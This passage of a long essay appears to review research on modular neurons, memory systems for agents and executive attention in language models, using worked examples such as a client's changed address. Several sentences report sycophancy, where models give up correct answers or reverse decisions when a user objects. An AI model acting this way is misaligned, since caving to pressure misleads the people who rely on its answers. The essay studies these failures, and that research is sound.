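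The researchers also compared the wording of the prompts. The best of four measures of similarity in meaning reproduced the domains with an agreement of only 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after allowing for prompt similarity, but the effect of domain was much smaller with the measure based on whole sentences than with the other three. Some of the grouping may therefore reflect similar prompts. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

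### How separate the parts are

The modules are less sharply divided than the parts of a machine. The specialised neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and later layers, although language also has many in the early layers. Even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from a model with two million would share about two.

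The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05 percent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 percent. Some of this decline is inevitable, since larger sets overlap more, but Han and colleagues also conclude that the less important neurons are less specialised.

The accuracy losses are large partly because the intervention gives the model misleading information instead of merely removing what it had. When the researchers set the neurons of Qwen2.5-32B to their average activations, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the losses within physical and social reasoning were below 2 points. These losses were still larger than those in other domains, so the neurons are specialised, but the model could do most of the tasks without the information they usually carry,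 and it lost much less than someone with global aphasia does.

The study also leaves out most of what would reveal inconsistency. Han and colleagues kept only the problems where a model answered both versions correctly, so they did not examine what happens when it contradicts itself. Most tasks were short questions with brief answers. They measured activity only at the last token before the answer, and they did not measure attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They also assigned some tasks to domains by hypothesis, because no brain scans had shown which network people use for them.

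### Mixed results from other methods

Earlier studies found a clear language module but less evidence of other modules. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a neuroscience method called a localizer. Neuroscientists use it to find a person's language network by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in language models, then disabled the 1 percent of units whose activity differed most between the two.

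All ten models tested this way became much worse at language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one kept repeating "fool". When random units were disabled instead, the usual ending, "jumps over the lazy dog", mostly survived. But similar tests found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and for reasoning about other people's beliefs in only four.

These models had at most 13 billion parameters. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the reasoning localizers to 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the most active units did no more damage overall than disabling random ones, and on mathematics, disabling the least active units did the most damage. These results make it less likely that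 modules for reasoning appear in larger models. Four of the 16 models were also in Han and colleagues' study, so the results probably differ because a localizer selects units that are active during a task, whereas attribution patching selects neurons that affect the answer.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also criticise the localizer studies because localizers tend to select neurons with unusually large activations. These activations can be up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and disturbing the neurons can wreck a model's performance on any task. Setting them to zero then looks like the loss of a language module. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that models without their language units cannot understand any question put to them in words, which is unlike what happens in people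 with aphasia.

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task almost as well as the whole, even when the rest of the network receives misleading input. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks tested formal competence, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and the other five tested functional competence, such as recalling a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

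Circuits for two formal tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for a formal and a functional task, so there was no single language circuit. But the two kinds of task did separate when Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another. Circuits typically recovered 11 to 14 percent of the model's performance on tasks of the same kind, and 1 to 5 percent on tasks of the other kind. These percentages are small, but the formal tasks also formed a clear group when the researchers repeated the analysis on whole components, and then on single neurons, instead of on the connections between components.

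Hanna and colleagues grouped recalling a capital, comparing two dates and tracking objects together as functional tasks, although these are different kinds of thinking. Han and colleagues' results may explain why the tasks had so little in common.

### Modules for subjects, not faculties

There is now good evidence that language models have modules, at least if a module is a set of neurons that matters much more for one kind of task than for others. Buckner's slightly stricter definition also requires modules to share more information internally than with one another. Han and colleagues measured shared neurons and damage, not the flow of information.

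The four modules Han and colleagues found are vertical, each dealing with one subject, whereas the faculty proposal concerns horizontal faculties such as memory and executive control. A model could have all four modules and still lack every faculty on Buckner's list. A module for social reasoning might help a model work out that Ali is sad, but it would not help the model stick to that answer when a user disagrees.

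*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) links sycophancy and other failures to disruptions in groups of internal features, mostly in a model with 2 billion parameters.

The formal-reasoning module might be a partial exception. In people, arithmetic, logic and code engage the multiple demand network, which also supports working memory, attention and cognitive control. This network responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, including spatial and verbal ones, so it is a good candidate for a horizontal faculty. In the models, one group of neurons likewise contributes to sums written in digits or words, syllogisms and Python programs.

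But if these neurons provided general control, disabling them should also harm other kinds of reasoning. Disabling them lowered scores in the other domains by only 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 points from disabling the physical-reasoning neurons. The module therefore seems to be specialized for a broad subject, following exact rules. One could still argue that the neurons do provide general control, but that the other tasks were too easy to need much of it. A person can easily say how the loser of a competition feels, for example, so a loss of executive control might not show on such a task.

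Jamaa and colleagues found that disabling the units they had located with arithmetic harmed performance on questions about people's beliefs more than disabling the units they had located with stories about beliefs. This could be better evidence of a general faculty, since a part that handles difficulty in general might produce this pattern. But the method may simply be unreliable, because it also picked out units that mattered less for mathematics than the least active units did.

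### How to look for a horizontal faculty

Attribution patching with minimal pairs could miss a horizontal faculty completely. Suppose some neurons encode that the task is addition. They would have the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so the difference in the formula would be zero and so would their scores, even if the model could not do the sum without them. The method finds neurons that respond to what changes between the two versions, which in most of Han and colleagues' pairs is the content of the problem.

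A better test would keep the content the same and change the demand on the faculty being tested. To test executive control, two versions of a task could give the same facts but different instructions. A few of Han and colleagues' tasks already do this. One changes "ascending" to "descending" in a request to sort numbers, and another changes "easier to stack" to "harder to stack". The researchers grouped their results by subject, but they could also check whether such tasks use the same neurons in different subjects.

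Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed only the instruction, though within one subject. Their prompts stated whether there were connections from A to B, B to C and A to C. One instruction told the model to report the first fact, and another the second. The researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two instructions, then added it at an early layer of two models, with 9 and 14 billion parameters, while the written prompt still asked for the first fact.

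The models switched to reading the second fact. Two of the attention heads the researchers followed also began to respond more to that fact, although neither the prompt nor the weights had changed. An internal signal that determines which task the model performs is something like executive control. But the mechanism that carries this signal would count as a horizontal faculty only if it worked for grammar, physics and social questions as well as for connections between letters.

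The experiment also exposes a weakness in measures of overlap. If an attention head reads different facts under different instructions, two tasks can share that head even though it does a different job in each. Shared neurons are therefore not enough to show that a faculty works the same way on every subject.

Hanna and colleagues found another possible sign of a horizontal mechanism. In three of their tasks, the model must say who received a bottle of water, which object is in a box or what colour a textbook is. All three require it to keep track of which thing goes with which, whatever the things are. The circuits for these tasks had an average overlap of 0.27, more than twice the median for all pairs. The tracking might be part of working memory, or it might be a specialised skill for understanding described scenes.

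To find units that respond to demanding tasks in general, Jamaa and colleagues recommend adding logic puzzles and memory tasks to the arithmetic in their localizer. Researchers could then keep only the units that respond to difficulty in every kind of task, and disable them while the model does a kind of task that wasn't used to find them. If the units form a general faculty, disabling them should hurt performance there too, and more on hard problems than on easy ones.

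Even a successful test of this kind would not link the faculty to consistency. To test that link, researchers would have to disable the candidate neurons and measure whether the model gave in to objections more often, or forgot its instructions sooner in a long task, while still answering short questions correctly. That result would support the link, but it would also mean that the model already had at least part of the faculty Buckner wants to add.

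## Memory

Memory is one of the easier faculties on Buckner's list to add to a language model, since a scaffold can save text from one conversation and insert it into the next. A plain language model already has some kinds of memory, but it keeps no record of earlier conversations. That lack looks like an obvious cause of inconsistency, because the model can't check what it says today against what it said yesterday.

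### Four kinds of memory

Working memory holds what someone is thinking about now, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Episodic memory holds events, such as a lunch where a client mentioned she was moving house. Semantic memory holds facts, such as that York is in England, without details of when or where they were learned. Procedural memory holds skills, such as typing. Psychologists call episodic and semantic memory explicit, and they call procedural memory implicit because it guides behaviour without conscious recall.

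| Kind | Nearest thing in a language model or agent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The context window | It can hold a whole book word for word, while people hold a few items |
| Episodic | Earlier messages in the context window; an agent's saved transcripts | The model cannot recall a transcript unless the scaffold or a tool fetches it |
| Semantic | Facts in the weights | Training seldom adds a fact after one mention, and the model may not know where a fact came from |
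| Procedural | Skills in the weights; an agent's code | Facts and skills share the same weights, while brain damage can impair one and spare the other |

Researchers disagree about which kind of memory a language model's weights resemble. Wheeler and Jeunen compare them to procedural memory, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* also classes them as procedural. Proponents of complementary learning systems theory compare them to the semantic memory of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. If the weights are semantic memory, the model mainly lacks episodic memory, but if they are only procedural, it lacks semantic memory too.

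When a chatbot "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, software outside the model has usually saved the fact and adds it to each new conversation, as Bronsdon (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*. Engineers could train the fact into the weights instead, but this can damage the model's existing knowledge.

### Why new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores many facts in the same weights, so changing the weights to fit one fact also changes its answers about others. For example, suppose a tiny network predicts where clients live by multiplying three input features by three weights and adding the results. An output of 1 means Leeds, and 0 means York. Nora Lind has the features (1, 1, 0), and Omar Reyes has (0, 1, 1). The second feature, which they share, might be that they run bakeries.

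With the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the output for Lind is 1, which is correct because she lives in Leeds. The output for Reyes is 0.5, but he lives in York, so it should be 0. The standard training rule changes the weights by

Δw = −η(y − t)x,

where y is the output, t the target, x the client's features and η the step size. With η = 0.5, one step of training on Reyes changes the weights to (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). His output is now 0, as it should be, but Lind's has fallen from 1 to 0.75, although she hasn't moved. In general,

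change in Lind's output = −η × (error for Reyes) × (x_Lind · x_Reyes),

where the last factor here is the number of features the two clients share. A few more clients like Reyes could push Lind's output below 0.5, and the network would then place her in York. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a deep network, the formula holds approximately for small steps if one replaces the features with gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects each output.

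One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, so that the network relearns Lind's address while it learns Reyes's. Another is to reduce the overlap, as the hippocampus seems to do. Park (2026), in *Position*, describes a hippocampal region that responds to each event with only a few active neurons, so that even similar events activate mostly different ones. This would bring the last factor in the formula close to zero. Park contrasts this with language models, in which a text produces activity spread widely over the network. The modules that Han and colleagues found would not help much here, because they separate whole subjects such as physics and language, not one client's address from another's.

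### The argument from the hippocampus

Sangjun Park, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks that artificial general intelligence requires explicit memory like that of the hippocampus. One of his reasons is inconsistency. The argument has five steps:

1. People have two memory systems. The hippocampus can store an event or a fact after one exposure, and implicit memory builds up slowly through repetition and reward.
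2. Language models learn only in the implicit way, because training adjusts their weights gradually to reduce errors.
3. Knowing what one knows, and where one learned it, depends on explicit memory, and especially on episodic memory.
4. Language models therefore lack this knowledge of their own knowledge, and have nothing to ground their answers in.
5. As a result, they answer the same question differently after slight changes to the input.

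The distinction between two memory systems is well established, but explicit memory itself has parts that can fail separately. Park himself cites patients whose hippocampal damage impaired their episodic memory but left their semantic memory intact. A model could likewise have no memory of events and still have a stable store of facts.

The claim that language models learn implicitly describes pretraining well, but not what happens within a conversation. If a user mentions once that a friend has moved to York, the model can use that fact in its next reply. Park reasonably treats the context window as working memory, but the window also lets the model take in facts quickly, without repetition.

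Park also accepts that language models do far more than human implicit memory can. He attributes this to the amount of text they learn from and to a training method more powerful than anything the brain could use. This concession weakens the argument, because if enough implicit learning can produce abilities that people need explicit memory for, it might also produce consistency.

The link between self-knowledge and episodic memory is also doubtful. Most people are sure that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when they learned it, and the amnesic patient K.C. knew his own character.

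Park calls inconsistency under slight changes "inevitable" for a system without metacognition or grounding. However, GPT-6.2 Astra answered almost all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* consistently, without tools or stored notes. It still got a few variants wrong almost every time, but an inevitable flaw should be harder to reduce this far by training alone. Evidence from people with amnesia also weakens the argument, since damage to the hippocampus made their preferences only somewhat less consistent.

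Park's argument also risks being circular. He infers that a model lacks explicit processing if it fails on one problem but solves a closely related one that requires the same knowledge. But that inconsistency is what he wants to explain. By the same standard, most people would lack explicit memory for the logic of the Wason task, because they apply it when the task is about drinkers but not when it is about letters and numbers.

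Park proposes a test that would avoid this circular reasoning. Researchers would train a model on text with no multiplication problems, then teach it addition and the definition of multiplication. If it could then multiply large numbers, this would be strong evidence of explicit memory. He would not be convinced by a model solving problems it used to fail, because companies collect their models' failures and train on them, so the model may succeed only because its training now covers those problems. That is a fair point about any single problem, but it means that little an existing model could do would count against his view.

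Park also lists eight requirements for an artificial explicit memory. It should, for example, store something after one experience, keep similar entries separate and recover a whole entry from part of it. Suppose it stores "Lind, address, Leeds" and later "Lind, address, York". Both entries match if the agent looks up "Lind, address". The memory must be able to return York immediately after storing it, but returning Leeds would equally satisfy the requirement to recover a whole entry from part of it. Park's requirements let old connections weaken as new ones form, but they include no rule for deciding that one entry has replaced another.

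### Keeping everything in the context window

An agent that works for months is inactive most of the time. *Building always-on agents* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent that starts when an event arrives, works in a session, saves information about what happened and stops again. The next session depends on what the scaffold carries over.

The simplest method is to carry over everything. If the context window is long enough, the scaffold can give the model the whole history, including the January message with Lind's address in Leeds and the June message saying she has moved to York. Nothing is lost, but the model has to treat the York address as replacing the Leeds one. If the history is too long for the window and the scaffold summarises it, the summary may keep the wrong address.

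*MoM* (2026) reports a test of this kind using a long stream of facts, in which later facts replaced some earlier ones. The questions asked for the current value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions that needed only one fact, with each figure based on 100 questions.

| What the model received | Shortest history | Medium | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 32% | 31% | 0% |
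| Entries from Mem0, a system that updates and deletes what it stores | 36% | 45% | 30% |
| The twelve best-matching facts | 71% | 72% | 86% |
| The twelve best-matching facts, labelled in order | 94% | 94% | 90% |

Given the whole of the shortest history, the model gave an outdated value in 79.7 percent of the cases where the researchers could trace the changes. The right answer was in its context window nearly every time, so a missing memory can't explain these errors. Once a search had narrowed the facts down to twelve, labelling them by their order solved most of the problem. Stronger models would probably need less help, but these results suggest that a longer context window alone does not keep an agent's facts up to date.

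### Searching stored text

The second method stores the history outside the context window and searches it when needed. The search usually ranks entries by how similar they are to the question. "Lind lives in Leeds" and "Lind lives in York" are about equally similar to "Where does Lind live?", so the agent may retrieve either or both. The same can happen with an old and a new refund policy.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, call the harm done by such entries memory pollution. Suppose that a search returns the old address with probability ξ, and that the agent then uses it with probability η. Outdated entries therefore cost the agent at least ξη in success compared with a memory that has removed them. If b is the benefit of the entries that are still correct, memory is worse than no memory when

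ξη > b.

For example, if half of all searches return the old address and the agent then uses it 60 percent of the time, the old address lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points. If the rest of the memory raises success by only 20 points, the agent would do better without the memory.

Zhou and colleagues showed that a program can do worse with a memory than without one if the memory keeps outdated entries. In 50 simulated runs of 160 tasks each, a program had to choose the right tool for each task, and at some point the benchmark reversed the rules for which tool was right without announcing it. While the rules were reversed, the program succeeded 30.9 percent of the time with no memory, 21.0 percent with a memory that only added entries about what had worked, and 95.0 percent with a memory that also withdrew entries after they stopped working.

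Bronsdon quotes the first two figures as a warning about agents, but Zhou and colleagues tested fixed programs instead of a language model to keep random sampling from affecting the results. Each program followed whatever its memory returned. A language model might notice the conflict or ignore the memory. In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions about changing facts. It was right 58.3 percent of the time with a memory that kept every entry, and 89.0 percent with one that replaced each old value with the new one. The test did not include a run without memory.

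Replacing the old value is easy when someone states the new one, as Lind might. It is harder when the agent has to infer the change from failures, such as parcels that come back. Zhou and colleagues estimate the reliability of an entry as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

where s counts the times that evidence supported the entry and f the times that evidence contradicted it. They withdraw an entry when q falls below 0.3, provided there are at least five observations. If ten parcels had reached Lind in Leeds, this rule would keep her old address until 25 had come back. They therefore add a second rule that withdraws an entry after a poor run of recent results. The rule makes the memory quicker to give up an outdated address, but also quicker to give up a correct one after a few unrelated delivery problems.

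Another test used preferences that changed. During the reversal, the success rate was 13.8 percent with a memory that only added entries, compared with 83.7 percent with no memory. Over the whole test, the best version of Zhou and colleagues' system did not differ significantly from no memory, so a well-maintained memory prevented harm but brought no clear benefit.

Search can also miss a correct entry. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) discusses Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve with experience, and describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. The framework automatically selected six memory entries before it saw each task, so the right rule appeared on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle returned and its rule was available. Lorica recommends comparing every agent with an identical one whose memory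 is wiped between tasks, because an agent can solve 95 percent of its tasks without getting any better at them.

### Files that the agent writes and edits

An agent can keep its own notes instead of only adding to a history. A tool lets the model create, read and change files that remain after the session ends. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the developer decides where and how to store them. In an internal test of complex searches, Anthropic found that combining such a memory with automatic clearing of old material from the context window improved performance by 39 percent. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the memory.

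When Lind moves, the agent can open her file and change Leeds to York. The old address can still remain in memory if the agent earlier copied it into another file, such as a delivery plan, or if the agent fails to find the entry it should change. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system called ERASE, which looks up the stored entries most similar to each new fact and lets a language model rewrite or delete them. With the model GLM-4.6 making the edits, 98.0 percent of the answers drawn from the memory were correct. When new facts arrived under a short form of a name, accuracy fell to 81.3 percent. A message about "Lind" might not retrieve the entry for "Nora Lind", so the agent would add York without removing Leeds.

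The other three systems in *StaleBench* failed in other ways. A new version of Mem0 dropped the step that decides between conflicting entries. Graphiti makes the decision but doesn't use it when retrieving entries. LangMem either keeps everything or rewrites it as a chronology, depending on the language model it uses. A smaller model running ERASE made the worse mistake of deleting facts unrelated to the new information.

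Deleting old entries is risky even when the agent finds the right one. Suppose a colleague mistakenly reports that Lind has moved to York, and later says only that York was wrong. The agent can restore Leeds only if it still has that address. In *MoM*'s test of this situation, a memory that kept previous versions recovered the original value in 100 percent of cases, and one that deleted them recovered it in none. Graphiti also recovered none, although it keeps replaced facts, because it has no operation to make them current again. An agent therefore needs to keep the old address but stop using it, which requires a record of which address is current.

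An agent also has to decide what to write down. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem, since the agent has to judge what will matter before it knows what comes next. In one experiment, which 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) describes in detail, Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5, a much newer model, had nine files and an index, and had won four badges.

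Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it encountered, and much of this soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept plans and rules it had tested. For example, after failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had worked.

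Fable 5 is a far more capable model, so its tidier notes may explain little of its progress. But an agent can be more consistent if it doesn't store what it can look up, because a copy can differ from the original. If the firm's customer database holds Lind's address, the agent should look it up there instead of copying it into a file.

Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of notes. Claude answered a series of questions about a database, each in a new session. After each answer, it received the correct one and could write a note to help with later questions. Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with untested guesses about its mistakes. Opus 5 was the first model to test its guesses, turn them into rules and record how it had verified them. The notes improved scores, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the gain when Anthropic told them to record only their failures.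 Sonnet 4.6 answered more than half of the questions without first reading its notes, and its score almost doubled when it was told to read them first and test its guesses.

### Consolidation between sessions

In people, the hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep and quiet rest, and the neocortex gradually stores some of them as lasting knowledge. Engineers have copied the idea in a process they call "dreaming", in which a language model reads an agent's notes and transcripts between sessions, corrects errors, merges duplicates and rewrites the notes. This only loosely resembles what the brain does, because it edits text files instead of changing neural connections.

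One of the Pokémon runs shows why this can help. To get past a mountain, Claude had to enter a cave in the west and leave it in the east. A ledge near the entrance dropped players back onto the road they had come from. Claude wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side. When it left the building, it concluded that it had already passed the mountain, walked on and fell off the ledge. It then decided that it had gone too far west, and kept the note. It fell three times, retreated to the previous town and never got past the mountain.

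Anthropic then ran a dreaming session on the same notes. Claude compared them with the transcript and corrected the mistake, and in the new run it reached the next city. This is a single case, chosen because the notes contained a known error, but it shows that the transcript already contained the information needed to correct the note and that the agent had not used it while playing.

For Lind's address, a dreaming session could find the message from June and change every file that still mentions Leeds. Until it runs, both addresses remain. It can't correct an address if no transcript mentions the move, and several sessions running at once can overwrite each other's work. In a task on company contracts, several agents writing to one shared table did this and captured only 41 of 57 required facts. According to Lorica, they captured all 57 once each contract had its own page with the terms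 quoted word for word.

Consolidation can also organise notes into a wiki of linked pages. Anthropic built one from about 350,000 documents and tested it with 25 questions. Claude met 53 percent of the grading criteria with search alone, 61 percent with search and the finished wiki, and at most 48 percent with the wiki alone. In another case, the wiki grew to 1.77 times the size of the documents it was supposed to condense. Such a wiki adds places where outdated information, such as an old address, can remain.

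Some scaffolds insert the most important notes into every session so that the agent doesn't have to search for them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. Automatic loading makes retrieval reliable, but an error in the loaded notes reaches every session. The model may also fail to follow the notes. According to Claude Code's documentation, the model follows long instruction files less closely than short ones.

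### Changing the weights

Training the new address into the weights would make it available in every session without a search. But the formula for overwriting suggests two risks. If Lind's address shares many features with other clients' addresses, training on it may change those too. If two questions about Lind share few features, training on one may hardly affect the other, so the model might answer "York" when asked where Lind lives and still write "Leeds" on a delivery label. The network would then hold both addresses, and nobody could find the outdated one by searching for it.

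General skills may be better stored in weights than in external memory. In a puzzle experiment that Lorica describes, engineers trained a model with 9 billion parameters using guidance from a stronger one. When two users shared the smaller model, its success on puzzles it had not seen rose from about 18 to 62 percent. A file of puzzle answers could not have produced that gain, though some of it came from learning to use the agent framework. Lorica adds that people can inspect, correct and undo changes to an external memory more easily than changes to weights.

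### What memory does for consistency

A memory makes an agent's repeated answers agree only if the agent retrieves the same entry each time. The framework that retrieved the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions could use a rule to solve a puzzle on one attempt and have to work without it on the next. Unreliable retrieval therefore adds to the variation that sampling already causes.

Rewording a question causes a similar problem, because a search depends on the words in the question. A question about "Lind" and one about "Nora Lind" may bring up different addresses. Notes that the scaffold loads into every session avoid this, but only a few can fit.

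Logical consistency benefits least from memory. The best method in *MoM*'s table scored at least 90 percent on single facts, but on questions that required combining several facts it scored 14, 10 and 8 percent at the three history lengths. Zhou and colleagues' system scored 89.0 percent on single facts and 4.0 percent on combinations. So an agent could know that Lind lives in York and still send her parcel from the Leeds depot.

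Memory should help most clearly across sessions, since a new session can't take account of an old one without some record of it. But a record of a decision doesn't make a model keep to it. Some models in Lee and Park's study reversed most of their decisions even with the earlier ones in the prompt, and models in Tang and colleagues' study gave up correct answers that were still in the conversation. For opinions and choices, models seem to have less trouble remembering an earlier position than giving it the right weight.

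Memory can help an agent keep to a purpose if the agent records its goals and rereads them. Fable 5 kept its current goals in its index file, and Opus 5.5, which used a similar set of notes, finished the game. Nobody has separated the effect of these notes from the ability of the models that wrote them. Even when a goal is written down, everything else in the context window also influences what the model does.

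Memory can also make an agent consistently wrong. While its note about the building stayed uncorrected, Claude kept acting on the same false belief, even though each fall was evidence against it. It would have scored well on a measure that counted only whether its beliefs agreed over time. Similarly, an agent that stores Lind's old address and never verifies it will send every parcel to Leeds, whereas an agent with no memory would have to ask her where she lives.

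## Attention and planning

An agent can write its goal in a file, reread the file every session and still drift from the goal. People keep to a goal by attending to what it requires and planning their steps. Buckner lists attention and executive function among the parts that language models lack. This may sound odd because a central operation in a transformer is also called attention.

### Two meanings of attention

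In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

updateᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query. The same kind of formula turns scores into token probabilities, with √d in place of the temperature.

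Suppose a prompt describes the word RED printed in blue ink and asks for the ink's colour. When the model is about to answer, the score inside the exponential might be 3 for "blue" and 1 for "RED". If we ignore all other tokens, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The answer depends mostly on "blue", but "RED" still contributes, because the formula never gives a weight of exactly zero. With ten distracting words that each score 1, the weight on "blue" falls to 0.42, and with forty to 0.16. Training can counteract this by widening the gap between the scores, and a large network has many attention heads and layers in which to do so.

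Psychologists mean something else by attention. *Can Rhesus Monkey Learn Executive Attention?* describes *executive attention* as effortful control over what a person or animal processes, particularly when something else competes for attention. A loud bang attracts your attention whatever you are doing, but you have to direct it to look for a friend's red hat in a crowd. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* describes attention as the output of executive control. A controller chooses which task to pursue and signals to other systems what to select.

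A transformer has no separate controller of this kind, and its attention mixes information instead of selecting one thing and excluding the rest. But a goal can still affect the mixing, because the query at the point of answering depends on the instruction. "Name the ink" and "read the word" can therefore produce different attention weights. In Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment, an internal signal that stood for a different instruction changed which fact the attention heads responded to.

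Attention in transformers also has a bottleneck, but it differs from the one psychologists describe. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) argue that models fail at reasoning over large parts of their input because attention heads can carry only a limited amount of information accurately. Working out whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, for example, needs a lot of this capacity. A person's bottleneck can be useful because it keeps out irrelevant information, but the limit on attention heads holds back relevant information too.

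### Tests of distraction

The standard test of executive attention is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words such as RED printed in blue. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes with naming the colour. People slow down but remain accurate, even on long lists.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to language models that accept images. According to the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test* (PNAS Nexus), GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly on lists of five mismatched words, 57 percent on lists of ten and 15 percent on lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled lists of twenty words but named 24 percent of the colours correctly on lists of forty. When lists contained both matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched words fell almost to zero. GPT-5, Claude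 Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results.

Poor vision may explain some of these errors, since finding forty words in an image and identifying their colours is hard for models anyway. But poor vision alone should still produce some correct answers by luck. Accuracy near zero suggests that the models were reading the words instead of naming their colours. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten mismatched colour words without any instructions. It recognised the Stroop task but got three of the ten colours wrong.

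Text versions of the task remove the problem of vision. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a written label in place of the ink. Accuracy fell from 92.6 percent when word and label matched to 55.5 percent when they conflicted, compared with a fall from 97.6 to 92.5 percent in people. The effect was much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, where conflict increased errors by about 4 percentage points more than in people, a difference small enough to be chance. On another task, which required withholding a response to one colour, none of these nine models responded when they should not have, while people did so 21 percent of the time. The study did not test closed models such as GPT-5, and the people in the comparison had to respond quickly to real colours.

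The wording of the instruction matters too. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used the question "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the colour of the ink or the colour the word names. Most models did much worse when the two conflicted, but the size of the effect depended on how specific the prompt was. In a related test of small models, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave familiar words new definitions. The old meanings interfered more when the prompt presented the new definitions as rules of a game than when it presented them in a technical document. Some apparent failures of attention may therefore occur because the model has not worked out which task is intended.

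Other tasks require a change of goal. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a person must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, mostly released in 2024, on 102 cards shown one at a time. The models could repeat fifty digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven, but their card-sorting accuracy was well below the 70 to 80 percent typical of people. Seeing more cards under the same rule did not help them the way it helps people. Reasoning improved the models' scores on a simpler test of ignoring distractors, but not on card sorting.

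So a huge working memory did not give these models control. This fits the faculty proposal, which treats memory and executive function as separate parts. But if one faculty of control served several tasks, scores on those tasks should correlate. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five traditional groups, including working memory and cognitive control, and used the groups to help predict the scores of models they had set aside. These groups did not predict scores reliably better than random ones, and about 15 percent of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. The result concerns 13 tasks rewritten as text, and Hou and colleagues note that it can't show that models lack these abilities.

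The evidence so far suggests that attention in a large transformer can do much of the selecting that a goal requires, at least over a short text. The 2025 models failed when they had to keep applying an instruction down a long list. The model given long histories in *MoM* failed similarly, giving outdated facts even though the current ones were in its context window. Both results fit Buckner's claim that models drift away from a problem. But larger models did better on the text version, which suggests that drift might shrink without a new attention module.

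### Broadcasting to every module

A mind with many parts needs some way to make them work on the same problem. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed to explain consciousness, is one account of how this happens. As *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes it, specialised processors work in parallel and compete for a shared workspace with limited capacity. The workspace briefly holds the winning content and broadcasts it to all the processors, including those for memory, language and action.

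Such a design might make an agent more consistent. Suppose a travel agent's memory module holds a customer's old budget while its planning module holds the new one. If the new budget wins the competition, both modules receive it and can work from the same figure.

Some language models contain specialised "experts" and a router that sends each token to a few of them, but this is not a global workspace. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that the experts share one space of representations, and that these models don't pass a single piece of content through a narrow channel and then broadcast it to all the experts.

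*Cognibit* (2026) describes agents for a social app that do have a workspace. Ten times a second, each module calculates how important its content is. The emotion module uses the formula

salience = 0.2 + 0.8 × emotional intensity,

so an insult with an intensity of 0.9 scores 0.92. The program rescales the scores and picks the highest, or tries to combine the top three if none passes a threshold of 0.7. It then sends the winning content to every module, and the memory module, for instance, can take the emotion into account.

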